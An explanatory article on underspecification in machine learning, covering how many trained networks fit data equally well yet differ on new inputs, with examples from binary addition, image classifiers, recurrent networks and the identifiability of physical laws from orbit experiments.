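# Can training select the true model of the world from many that fit the data equally well?

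## What does it mean for a trained network to hold a true model of the world?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a pair of numbers, into an output, such as a label or a sum. Its output for a given input depends on its parameters, which are many adjustable numbers that usually start at random values. Training adjusts them using examples with known answers. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

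Researchers also measure the loss on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind kept out of training, because a network that had only stored its training examples would do badly on them. Neither the training loss nor the held-out loss covers out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind not found in the training data.

A solution is a setting of the parameters at which training could end. Many solutions usually reach nearly the same loss on both training and held-out data, so they are equally good by the only standard used in training and ordinary testing. Some may work by the rules that produced the data, while others reproduce the data by other means. The difference matters in practice because a network that predicts well only near its training data may fail badly when people use it in new conditions, as Freeborn (2026) points out in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning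 Systems*.

### A table of sums or the carrying rule

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives a small example of how many solutions can fit one dataset. Suppose a transformer, the network design behind most language models, has trained to zero loss on adding two 3-digit binary numbers. There are eight such numbers, 000 to 111, so there are 64 ordered pairs. The network could hold a table with 64 entries, or it could hold the carrying rule that children learn in school: start at the right, add the two digits and any carry, write 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even, and carry 1 to the next place if the total is 2 or more. For 011 + 001 (3 + 1 in decimal), the rule writes 0 and carries 1, writes 0 and carries 1, then writes 1, which gives 100, or 4.

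The rule and the table agree on all sums of 3-digit numbers. Given 1000 + 0001, the rule returns 1001 and the table has no entry. Lopez-Paz adds a more troubling possibility, a network that carries correctly for three digits but makes mistakes on longer numbers, because the loss doesn't constrain its answers there. Binary numbers of up to four digits form 256 pairs, of which 192 lie outside the training data, and each answer can be any of 32 five-digit strings. So 32 to the power 192, or 2 to the power 960, functions agree on all 64 training sums, and exactly one of them is addition. Testing on held-out 3-digit sums reveals whether a network stored only the pairs it saw, but not whether a rule that is right for every 3-digit pair fails on longer numbers.

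Philosophers have an older version of this puzzle. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (Dawes, Segert and colleagues, 2025) connects it with Saul Kripke's sceptic, who asks how a finite list of sums could show that someone is adding rather than following another rule that has agreed with addition so far.

Whether a real network holds the true model is not always clear-cut. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained small transformers on 3-digit decimal sums and found separate parts that add digits, decide where a carry is due and add it. Yet after this training, networks with room for six digits got only 10–15% of 6-digit sums right. In the one network that Kruthoff examined closely, all the parts of the carrying procedure had formed after about 500 passes through the data, but further training on 3-digit sums eroded them. Adding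 just 100 six-digit sums to the training data made networks nearly perfect on six digits. Dawes and colleagues used small recurrent networks, which apply the same parameters at every step, and fed them one pair of digits at a time from the right. When the carrying rule was suitable, networks trained only on 3-digit numbers could also add 6-digit ones. But this design builds in part of the true model, because it treats every place alike.

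Testing on longer numbers distinguishes the solutions only if adding those numbers produces long chains of carries. In random binary sums, the chance that a carry travels *k* places is 2 to the power −*k*, so a chain of more than 20 carries is very rare. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) reports that one early network design usually handled chains of 20 but failed on chains of 30, a fault that tests on random numbers would have missed.

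### Four ways in which equally good solutions can differ

Four kinds of difference between solutions need separate labels, because some don't matter and others determine whether a network has the right model at all.

(a) *Relabelled neurons.* A network's neurons are its small computing units. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts *n*! such arrangements for a layer of *n* neurons, or 3,628,800 for ten neurons. In networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive totals and output zero otherwise, one can also double everything that enters a neuron and halve what leaves it. These changes are harmless because the network still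 computes the same function.

(b) *Same outputs on every input, different internal organisation.* If a network can accept only 3-digit numbers, the table and the carrying rule give the same answer to every sum, so no test of its answers will reveal which it holds. The difference can still matter if someone trains the network further. Kruthoff took a network in which the carrying parts had formed and trained it on 500 six-digit sums. It reached 94% accuracy on 6-digit addition with only tiny changes to its parameters, whereas a bare table would have offered nothing to reuse. Accuracy is also poor evidence of a human-like procedure. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues trained transformers to add four numbers, and the networks mastered the leading digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. The order of learning does not establish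 what the finished network computes, but it is a reason not to assume the schoolbook method. Examining the network's internal workings may not settle the question either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists every candidate explanation for some very small networks and finds that several algorithms can fit the workings of the same network.

(c) *Same outputs on the training distribution, different outputs elsewhere.* Once the network accepts longer numbers, the table, the carrying rule and the rule that works only up to three digits all give different outputs. Solutions that perform equally well on average on one kind of data may not do so on another. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can return several such solutions.

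(d) *Different laws can fit every available observation.* *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object circling a fixed centre. Its inward acceleration could fall with the square of its distance from the centre, as with gravity, or grow in proportion to that distance, as with a spring. In units where both accelerations equal 1 at radius 1, an object that starts there with sideways speed 1 follows the same circle with the same timing under either law. Even an endless, noiseless recording of this motion could not show which law holds, so statisticians would say the law is not identifiable from such recordings.

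Whether a case falls under (c) or (d) depends on what an investigator can do. If the object is released from rest at radius 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. An investigator who can perform that release faces a gap in the data that new data would close, but one who can only watch the object move in its circle cannot collect that data.

### What makes something inside a network a world model

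The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that vision researchers may judge a world model by how faithful its images look, and reinforcement learning researchers by whether it improves performance on a task. For questions about a network's insides, the most usable definition comes from *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025). Its core requirement is that the network's computation passes through a representation of whatever produced the data.

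Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *W* is a real living room. A camera turns the room into an image, the first part of the robot's network turns the image into a pattern of neural activity *Z*, and the rest of the network turns *Z* into motor signals. The candidate world model *M* is the robot's state on a floor plan, which is much simpler than the room. A person could look at the room and mark the robot's place on the plan. The place could also be computed from *Z* with some function *g*. If the two methods always give the same place, *Z* contains a model of the room. In symbols, φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) for every state *w* of the room, where α is the camera, *f*₁ the first part of the network and φ the person's marking.

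Both φ and *g* have to be simple in a sense fixed beforehand. For *g* this often means a linear function, a weighted sum of neuron activities, which is the usual form of a probe (a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity). Without the restriction the definition would be empty, since a sufficiently elaborate *g* could do all the work itself. Li and colleagues add further conditions that exclude trivial cases or mark limits:

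- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. If the camera image already displayed the robot's coordinates in a corner, finding them inside the network would show nothing.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. A network whose task is to report the robot's position must represent that position somewhere.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of what the network does. The place on the floor plan should suffice to predict how the robot moves, and a change to the representation should change the movement accordingly.
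- It is *local* if all this holds only for some states of the world.

The "learned" condition is stricter than it looks, because a probe can find a feature that training did not have to build. In binary addition, a carry enters the third place exactly when the numbers formed by the last two digits of each input, each from 0 to 3, add up to at least 4. A weighted sum of the input digits and a threshold can already detect this, so finding the carry inside a network with a probe of this type does not show that the network learned it. Evidence that the network uses the carry is harder to get by accident. When Kruthoff disabled the final processing block of the two-layer networks, they still got at least 90% of the digits right in sums without carries, but at places that needed a carry, 86% or more of the digits were exactly one too low. So the networks did rely on a carrying step, though their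 failure on longer sums suggests that this step was local.

On this definition, a network can answer perfectly without having a world model. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. Real networks satisfy the equations only approximately, so a network may use a world model for part of its work and rules of thumb for the rest.

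The definition covers states of the world but not how actions change them, which Li and colleagues leave for later work. *Agentic World Modeling* focuses on these changes. Its world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A true model must get both the states and the rule of change right. Yuan and Liu's two orbiting objects have identical positions and velocities at every moment but follow different laws, so a network could represent the positions perfectly and still have the wrong law.

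### What "true" and "reliably" can mean

A true model of the world doesn't have to be complete, since no network or scientist could meet that standard. No useful model contains everything. A floor plan leaves out the colour of the sofa, and Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick on the map with too many details to be useful. Freeborn makes the same point with astronomy. Kepler could derive the planets' positions from ellipses, and Newton could derive the ellipses from a force law. Each understood something real while leaving a good deal out.

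Notation is also a matter of choice. A floor plan remains correct if someone turns it upside down or redraws it in inches. Dawes and colleagues give a less obvious example. In base 3, one can count 00, 01, 02, 10 and so on, carrying a 1, or one can count 00, 02, 01, 20 and so on, carrying a 2. The digits differ, but both systems add whole numbers of any length exactly. A network that had learned the second system would have a true model of addition in unfamiliar symbols. They also found carrying rules that only seem valid. In base 4, some rules work perfectly for two-digit numbers but give inconsistent answers for three-digit numbers.

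True structure is the set of states and rules that produced the data, up to differences of notation or coordinates that change no prediction. Yuan and Liu add that a claim to have recovered a law must state the coordinates, region and accuracy by which to judge it, though it need not use one particular formula. Their two laws are identical on the circle of radius 1. Averaged evenly over radii from 1 to 2, however, the squared difference between the accelerations is 21/8 − 2 ln 2, or about 1.24, which is larger than either acceleration squared at radius 1. Whether a network "has the law" can therefore depend on which of these regions we use to judge it.

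Another test, from Freeborn, is whether the model is shorter than a list of the data. The carrying rule covers eight cases (two digits and a carry, each 0 or 1) however long the numbers are, while the table grows fourfold with every extra digit and passes a million entries at ten digits. Freeborn acknowledges that brevity is not enough, because a rule that exploits a coincidence in the training data can also be short. Lopez-Paz would instead look for what stays the same when circumstances change, and the carrying rule passes that test too.

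Whether training finds a good solution reliably depends on how often it succeeds over repeated runs, because training involves chance. The starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random, and a number called the seed fixes both. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained the same transformer ten times on sums of up to 40 digits, keeping the examples in the same order and changing only the starting parameters. All ten runs reached a loss close to zero and added perfectly within 40 digits. The best run was also nearly perfect at 100 digits, but the others varied widely. In a further set of runs, the order of the examples also made a large difference. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes similar variation among five runs on identical data. One successful run shows that training can find a good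 solution, but it is little evidence of how often training will.

The same thing happens outside arithmetic. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six versions of a speech-recognition system, trained with different random seeds, had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of one another on held-out recordings similar to the training data. On a different collection of recordings, their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points.

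The outcome must be reliable across datasets as well as seeds, and Kruthoff's 100 extra sums show how much a few examples can change it. The strongest form of reliability would be a proof that covers every solution with minimal loss. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) gives proofs of this kind for sequences longer than any in training. They establish zero error at every length for several network designs, provided that the network has limited capacity but can express the true rule, and that the training data are diverse enough. They also assume unlimited data from the training distribution.

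## How different are the solutions that training returns?

Researchers can directly measure how much the solutions differ by training the same network several times, changing only the random seed. If every run ends at practically the same solution, it doesn't matter which one they keep. But if the runs differ in ways that held-out data do not reveal, researchers can't tell from a good test score which solution a given run has found.

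### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The problem is older than today's neural networks. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His main example is linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of variables. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five. Usually, many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Only one variable appears in more than one of the three such equations Breiman wrote out as an illustration, so they imply different explanations of what drives the outcome.

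Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, from new random starting parameters each time. The runs ended at 32 distinct minima (settings from which any small change raises the loss), all with about the same error on test data. He used this effect to criticise statisticians who assume a form of model, fit it and then infer nature's mechanism from the result. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that if many models fit equally well, such statisticians cannot determine which generated the data.

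### Equal test scores, unequal behaviour elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in modern networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar average error on data like the training data. If the procedure checks only that error, it returns an arbitrary one of these predictors, even if another has the right structure.

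Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and *D* is the average number of days they remain infectious. At first almost everyone is susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 fits, and so does β = 0.6 with *D* = 2.5. But an early case infects *R* = β*D* other people, which is 3 in the first version and 1.5 in the second. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, or about 30% in the first version and 6% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of *D*.

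For large networks nobody can list the equally good solutions in this way, so the group retrained each network several times, usually changing only the seed. They checked that the copies had nearly equal scores on held-out data, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose differences that ordinary testing misses. Comparing the copies helps rule out another common cause of failure, which is training data that favor the wrong rule. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, and one skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink. Every copy trained on such data should acquire the same fault, so if copies with equal scores have different faults, the data left the choice of solution open.

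In the image recognition experiment, the group trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. The BiT copies all started from one network already trained on a much bigger image collection, and differed only in their final training on ImageNet. The stress tests used distorted ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

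| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures also poorly predicted its score on distorted ones. Even on held-out ImageNet pictures, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time, so they made different mistakes despite their nearly equal accuracy.

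The table also shows that most of the failure on pixelated images was common to all the ResNet-50 copies, so the seed can't explain it. Pixelation lowered their average accuracy by 56 percentage points, while the copies typically differed from one another by only two or three.

The medical results are less clear-cut because the tests were smaller. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Chance would not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007), although only 287 images came from the new camera. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but not for the fifth. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied more on some skin types than overall. This variation seemed systematic for one skin type (*p* = 0.03) but was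 consistent with chance for another (*p* = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

### What later studies confirmed and qualified

Ordinary test scores vary between runs partly because a finite test set may happen to suit one copy better than another, even if both would do equally well on an unlimited supply of similar examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this effect from real differences in quality. For networks trained for the full 64 passes through their data, it estimates that the true error rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points. Shorter training seemed to leave more real variation. The estimate for full training supports treating fully trained copies as equally good on familiar data, which is the premise of the stress-test experiments.

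Language models show similarly small differences in loss. For models with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 between runs. Changing only the starting parameters or only the order of the data produced nearly as much variation as changing both. Yet combining the predictions of several runs improved the loss, so the runs must have made different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked such differences during training. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Later they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. Predictions converged sooner for frequent words than for rare ones.

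The speech-recognition experiment in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* is the closest recent counterpart to the D'Amour study. Its six runs agreed closely on familiar recordings but not on unfamiliar ones. All six started from identical parameters, so the seed could act mainly through the order of the examples and through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The run with the lowest error on familiar recordings had the highest error on unfamiliar ones, so choosing the best validation score would have selected the worst network for the unfamiliar recordings. Three runs of a model with four times as many parameters showed the same pattern, with a spread of 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 on unfamiliar ones.

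More data helped in that experiment, but not consistently. The researchers compared two influences on the differences in accuracy between groups of speakers: the seed and a deliberate change in how strongly the system compressed the audio. The seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of clean speech, but in only six with 960 hours of more varied speech. Yet the spread between seeds grew by a factor of 1.37 when the researchers went from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech alone. Variety may therefore matter more than quantity, although an experiment meant to separate the two was inconclusive.

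This variation also makes designs harder to compare, because one network may beat another only through a lucky seed. Simulations in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) indicate that claiming one medical-imaging model is better than another requires more evidence when results vary between seeds.

### What differs inside the networks

Recurrent networks carry a hidden state from one step of a sequence to the next, and researchers can follow how it changes, which makes it easier to compare the networks' behaviour with their internal workings. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, even though their outputs agreed on the training task. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy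 across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for what makes such differences larger or smaller.

They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a wave of a requested frequency, and tracking a position from directions and speeds. In the basic experiments they trained 50 networks per task from different starting parameters and stopped soon after the loss fell below a fixed threshold. They then compared the networks in three ways:

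- *Behaviour.* They doubled the delay between the pulses or, in the other tasks, the length of the whole trial. The standard deviation of the networks' losses on these longer trials measured how differently they behaved.
- *Dynamics.* They recorded each network's internal activity over time and fitted a linear rule that predicted the next step from earlier activity. The distance between two networks' rules, after the best rotation or reflection, measured how differently their activity evolved.
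- *Weights.* These are the parameters that set the strength of connections between neurons. The researchers renumbered the neurons of one network to match another as closely as possible, then measured the remaining distance between their recurrent connections.

| Factor increased | Behaviour on longer trials | Internal dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
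| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |

Regularisation here means a penalty that favours fewer connections or a simpler pattern of connections. Feature learning is the extent to which training builds new internal features rather than relying on the random ones present at the start. Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant when they varied network size, because larger networks otherwise tend to do less of it, which can make their dynamics less alike.

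A harder task imposes more demands at once, so fewer kinds of internal dynamics can satisfy them all. The networks' weights can still end up further apart, because they move more from their random starting values when the task is harder. Some of that distance may not affect the output, because the measure accounts for renumbered neurons but not for flipped signs. These networks use the tanh function, so flipping the sign of everything that enters and leaves a neuron doesn't change any output.

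Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike, but it made their losses on longer trials higher on average and more variable. This effect is the most troubling for anyone hoping to judge a network by its internal activity on familiar data, because similar activity during the training task did not ensure similar behaviour beyond it. Similar behaviour also does not mean that the networks are right, since 50 networks that all fail equally badly on longer trials would be perfectly consistent.

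Solutions from different runs can share some features and differ in others. In networks trained to switch between rhythms, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that the neurons responsible for one rhythm remained relatively independent of the others in most runs, although the networks' internal structures differed in other ways.

Repeated runs also miss some solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) searches for them by training networks one after another and penalising each new network if a linear function can predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. This produced networks that kept information in constantly changing patterns of activity, whereas the usual solutions kept it in stable states. Some of the new networks did better under difficult out-of-distribution conditions.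 Ordinary runs can therefore agree because the training method is biased towards certain solutions, even when others exist.

### A network whose solutions can all be written down

In most networks, researchers can only sample the possible solutions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies a network simple enough to describe them all. The network turns an input *x* into hidden activity *h* = W₁*x* and then into an output W₂*h* = W₂W₁*x*, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Let A be any invertible matrix of the right size, with an inverse A⁻¹ that undoes its effect. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, because W₂A⁻¹AW₁ = W₂W₁.

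Suppose the network must copy two numbers from input to output. The simplest solution sets both matrices to the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. Choosing A = [1 10; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, gives a second solution.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 10; 0 1] |
| W₂ | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 −10; 0 1] |
| Hidden activity for input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
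| Hidden activity for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Output for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of the two hidden activities | 0 | 0.995 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 204 |

The two networks give the same output for every possible input. In the first, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce unrelated activity, while in the second they produce activity in almost the same direction. A researcher who compared the networks by which inputs evoke similar activity would think they worked very differently. But a linear probe could read both input numbers from either network, because multiplying the second network's activity by A⁻¹ restores that of the first. Whether the difference counts as more than a change of coordinates therefore depends partly on the method of comparison.

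Noise in the inputs also affects these networks identically, since they compute the same function, but noise in the weights affects them differently. If every weight receives a small independent error with variance σ², the expected squared error in the output, averaged over the two inputs, is approximately σ² times the sum of the squared weights. That is 4σ² for the first network and 204σ² for the second, or 51 times as much.

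Braun and colleagues show that this contrast is general for two-layer linear networks. If a solution only has to minimise the loss, almost any pattern of internal similarities is possible. One of their networks correctly places items in a hierarchy even though its hidden activity forms the shape of an elephant when plotted. If the solution must also have the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the training data determine the internal similarities, and only rotations and reflections of the hidden activity remain free. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights restricts the internal similarities in a comparable way, but requiring good performance on new data does not. They found the same principles in simulations of nonlinear networks.

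Linear networks can also have equally good solutions that give different outputs on inputs outside the training data. If every training input in the copying task were a multiple of (1, 0), the loss would fix the first column of W₂W₁ and leave the second free. The network could then give any output for (0, 1) without raising its training loss. Training inputs that varied in both directions would fix the second column too, but would still leave the choice of A free.

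### When separate runs end at the same solution

With enough data, every training run reaches the same solution on some learning problems. *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2026) studies models that reduce each input to a single weighted sum, with one adjustable parameter per input variable. The loss can have many local minima, and with too little data, runs from different starting points end in different ones. In topological trivialization, these extra minima disappear once there are enough examples, and the training loss has the same arrangement of minima as the loss on unlimited data.

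In Montanari and Saeed's main example, the true outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They fit 200 parameters using the Tukey loss, which levels off for large errors so that outliers have little influence. For each of 30 datasets, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points. The runs nearly always reached the same solution when the ratio of examples to parameters was above a threshold, but reached very different ones below it. The threshold depends on the amount of noise. At the noise level they examined most closely, it was about five examples per parameter, or 1,000 examples for 200 parameters.

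The proof covers less than the simulations. It applies in the limit where the numbers of examples and parameters both grow large, with a fixed and sufficiently large ratio between them. Under further technical conditions, all local minima within a bounded region have the same training loss and lie at the same distance from the true parameters. Montanari and Saeed expect only one such minimum but do not prove it, and their formula for the exact threshold is a conjecture. Even above the threshold, the shared solution only estimates the true parameters, because the data contain noise.

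These conditions are far from those of large networks. The theory assumes Gaussian inputs, which vary in every direction and so test every part of the rule, unlike the inputs in the copying example, which were all multiples of (1, 0). It also assumes that the true outcome depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, apart from noise. A model with only one such sum has no hidden neurons to reorder. In a network with a hidden layer, reordering the neurons always gives an equivalent solution, so separate training runs could match only up to the order of their neurons.

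The amount of data can differ greatly too. The language models with 300 million parameters in *Pre-training under infinite compute* learned from 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about two tokens for every three parameters. Many models learn from far more text, but no one knows how much would make separate runs agree.

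## Can any amount of data settle which model is true?

With enough examples, the training runs in Montanari and Saeed's simulations nearly always reached the same solution. But more data doesn't always help. In the epidemic model of D'Amour and colleagues, a million more early case counts would let us estimate the growth rate more precisely, but not separate the transmission rate from the infectious period. A better optimiser wouldn't help either, because every pair of values with the right growth rate has the same loss. Separating the transmission rate from the infectious period takes a different kind of data, such as a direct measurement of how long patients stay infectious.

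### Exact identifiability and harmless differences

Statisticians call a structure identifiable when the permitted observations determine it uniquely. The definition assumes unlimited data, so it sets aside the ordinary uncertainty of small samples. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, apply the idea to world models. Let W₁ and W₂ be two candidate models, and let P(W) be the probability distribution of the observations that a learner would collect if W were true. This distribution depends on how the learner collects data, for example by watching or by acting. The candidates are exactly identifiable if, for every pair of them,

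P(W₁) = P(W₂) implies W₁ = W₂.

Requiring data to single out exactly one model is usually too strict. Suppose a robot faces a red block and a blue block. One model may store the red block's position in slot 1 and the blue block's in slot 2, while another does the reverse. If each model is consistent about its slots, both make the same predictions and support the same decisions. Identifiability up to equivalence allows for such differences by requiring only that P(W₁) = P(W₂) implies W₁ ~ W₂, where ~ means that the models differ only in ways that someone has declared harmless.

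Whether a difference between models is harmless depends on what the models are for. Two models may predict the same observations but disagree about what an action would do. That disagreement is harmless to a forecaster but may be disastrous for a robot. Kori and Russo recommend using the weakest equivalence that still preserves the prediction, intervention or decision the model is needed for.

### One orbit, two laws

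Yuan and Liu's two laws show how changing the experiment can make a law identifiable. An object moving in a circle of radius *r* at speed *v* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*r*, which is 1 when *r* and *v* are both 1. The gravity-like law gives an acceleration of 1/*r*² and the spring-like law gives *r*, so at radius 1 both give the required acceleration of 1.

Any mixture of the gravity-like and spring-like laws also fits this orbit. For example, an acceleration that is 30% gravity-like and 70% spring-like also equals 1 at radius 1. Infinitely many laws therefore fit a recording of the orbit perfectly, and the training loss would not favour any of them for a network trained on such recordings alone, like the transformers that researchers have trained on simulated orbits.

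Yuan and Liu calculate how much error this ambiguity causes. If a learner sees only the circle, its squared error, averaged over radii from 1 to 2, must be at least 0.31 under at least one of the two laws. This minimum is a quarter of the squared difference between the laws, which is 1.24. An even mixture of the laws achieves it, but that mixture is neither of the two candidates. Using a larger network or a longer recording cannot guarantee a smaller error.

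Now suppose the experimenter releases the object from rest at radius 2, where the gravity-like acceleration is 1/4 and the spring-like acceleration is 2. The experimenter measures the object's radius once, at time 0.4, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1.

- Under the spring-like law, the radius at time *t* is 2 cos *t*, so at time 0.4 it is 1.842.
- Under the gravity-like law, an auxiliary angle θ links radius and time: *r* = 2 cos² θ and *t* = 2(θ + sin θ cos θ). At time 0.4, θ is about 0.1003 and the radius is 1.980.
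- The two predictions differ by 0.138.

A rough check confirms these figures. If each acceleration kept its initial value, the object would fall ½ × 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.02 under the gravity-like law and ½ × 2 × 0.4² = 0.16 under the spring-like law.

If the two laws are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to choose the one whose prediction is closer to the measurement. The midpoint between the predictions is 1.911, which is 0.069, or 0.69 standard deviations of the noise, from each. The rule picks the wrong law when noise pushes the measurement past this midpoint, which happens 24.5% of the time.

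Averaging *n* independent releases divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*n*, so the chance of error becomes Φ(−√*n* × 0.138/0.2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. This is Φ(−2.18), or about 1.5%, for ten releases and 0.3% for 16. Repeating the circular orbit any number of times leaves the chance of error at 50%.

The choice of release matters a great deal too. Yuan and Liu calculate how many releases would bring the chance of error down to 1%:

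| Release radius | Time of measurement | Difference between predicted radii | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.083 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |

For one release point between radius 1 and radius 1.1, at about 1.031, both laws predict exactly the same radius at time 0.6. A second measurement at time 0.3 could separate them in principle, but the predictions differ by only 0.003 there, so the experimenter would need 22,772 releases, which may be impractical.

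### When experiments can recover a law, and what they cost

Yuan and Liu prove a general version of this result for compact classes of candidate laws. Roughly, a class is compact if a finite list of its members can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. For such a class, a learner with a large enough budget can bring its worst-case error arbitrarily close to zero if and only if, for every pair of different laws, some permitted experiment can tell the two apart.

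If no permitted experiment separates two laws, every possible record is equally likely under both, so no method can do better than a compromise between them. When experiments can separate the laws, the proof constructs a method that makes a finite list of representative worlds, repeats a set of experiments that separates them until the noise has mostly averaged out, and picks the world whose predictions best match the averages. Yuan and Liu acknowledge that the list could be too long for any real computer. The proof also assumes that the class contains the true law and that the experimenter knows how noisy the instruments are.

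Uncertainty about the instruments can create an ambiguity that no choice of control signal removes. Suppose a control signal *u* drives a system whose state *x* changes at the rate −*x* + *gu*, starting from zero, and a sensor displays *cx*. If *g* were twice as large and *c* half as large, the state would be twice as far from zero at every moment, but the display would be the same. This is true for every control signal, so trying more of them cannot help. To determine *c*, the experimenter has to put the system in a known nonzero state and see what the sensor displays.

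Another theorem gives the amount of data needed to learn a law when the candidates are limited only in how large the rates of change can be and how steeply they can vary. Let *d* be the total number of state and action variables and ε the acceptable mean squared error. With noisy measurements of the state, the amount of data needed grows like 1/ε raised to the power (*d* + 4)/2. With noisy measurements of the rate of change itself, the power is (*d* + 2)/2.

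For example, to halve its typical error, which divides ε by four, the learner must increase its budget by a factor of 2 to the power *d* + 4 if it measures states, or *d* + 2 if it measures rates. These factors are 32 and 8 with one variable, and 16,384 and 4,096 with ten.

The factors come from three requirements. The learner must divide the space of states and actions into cells half as wide, which means 2 to the power *d* times as many cells. In each cell, it needs four times as many measurements to halve the effect of noise. If it measures only states, it must also estimate each rate from how far the state moves in a short time. Because the rate changes during that time, the learner has to halve the time too. This halves the movement but not the noise, so the number of measurements needed is multiplied by four again.

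These are worst cases for a learner that knows almost nothing about the form of the law. Prior assumptions can greatly reduce the data needed, as with the two known candidates, which three well-chosen releases can separate.

### Hidden variables

In the orbit example, the learner is given the radius as a variable. A network that learns from images has to find the relevant variables as well as the law. Researchers once hoped that a network could find these variables from unlabelled images alone by learning a disentangled representation, in which each independent factor behind the images, such as an object's position or colour, affects a separate part.

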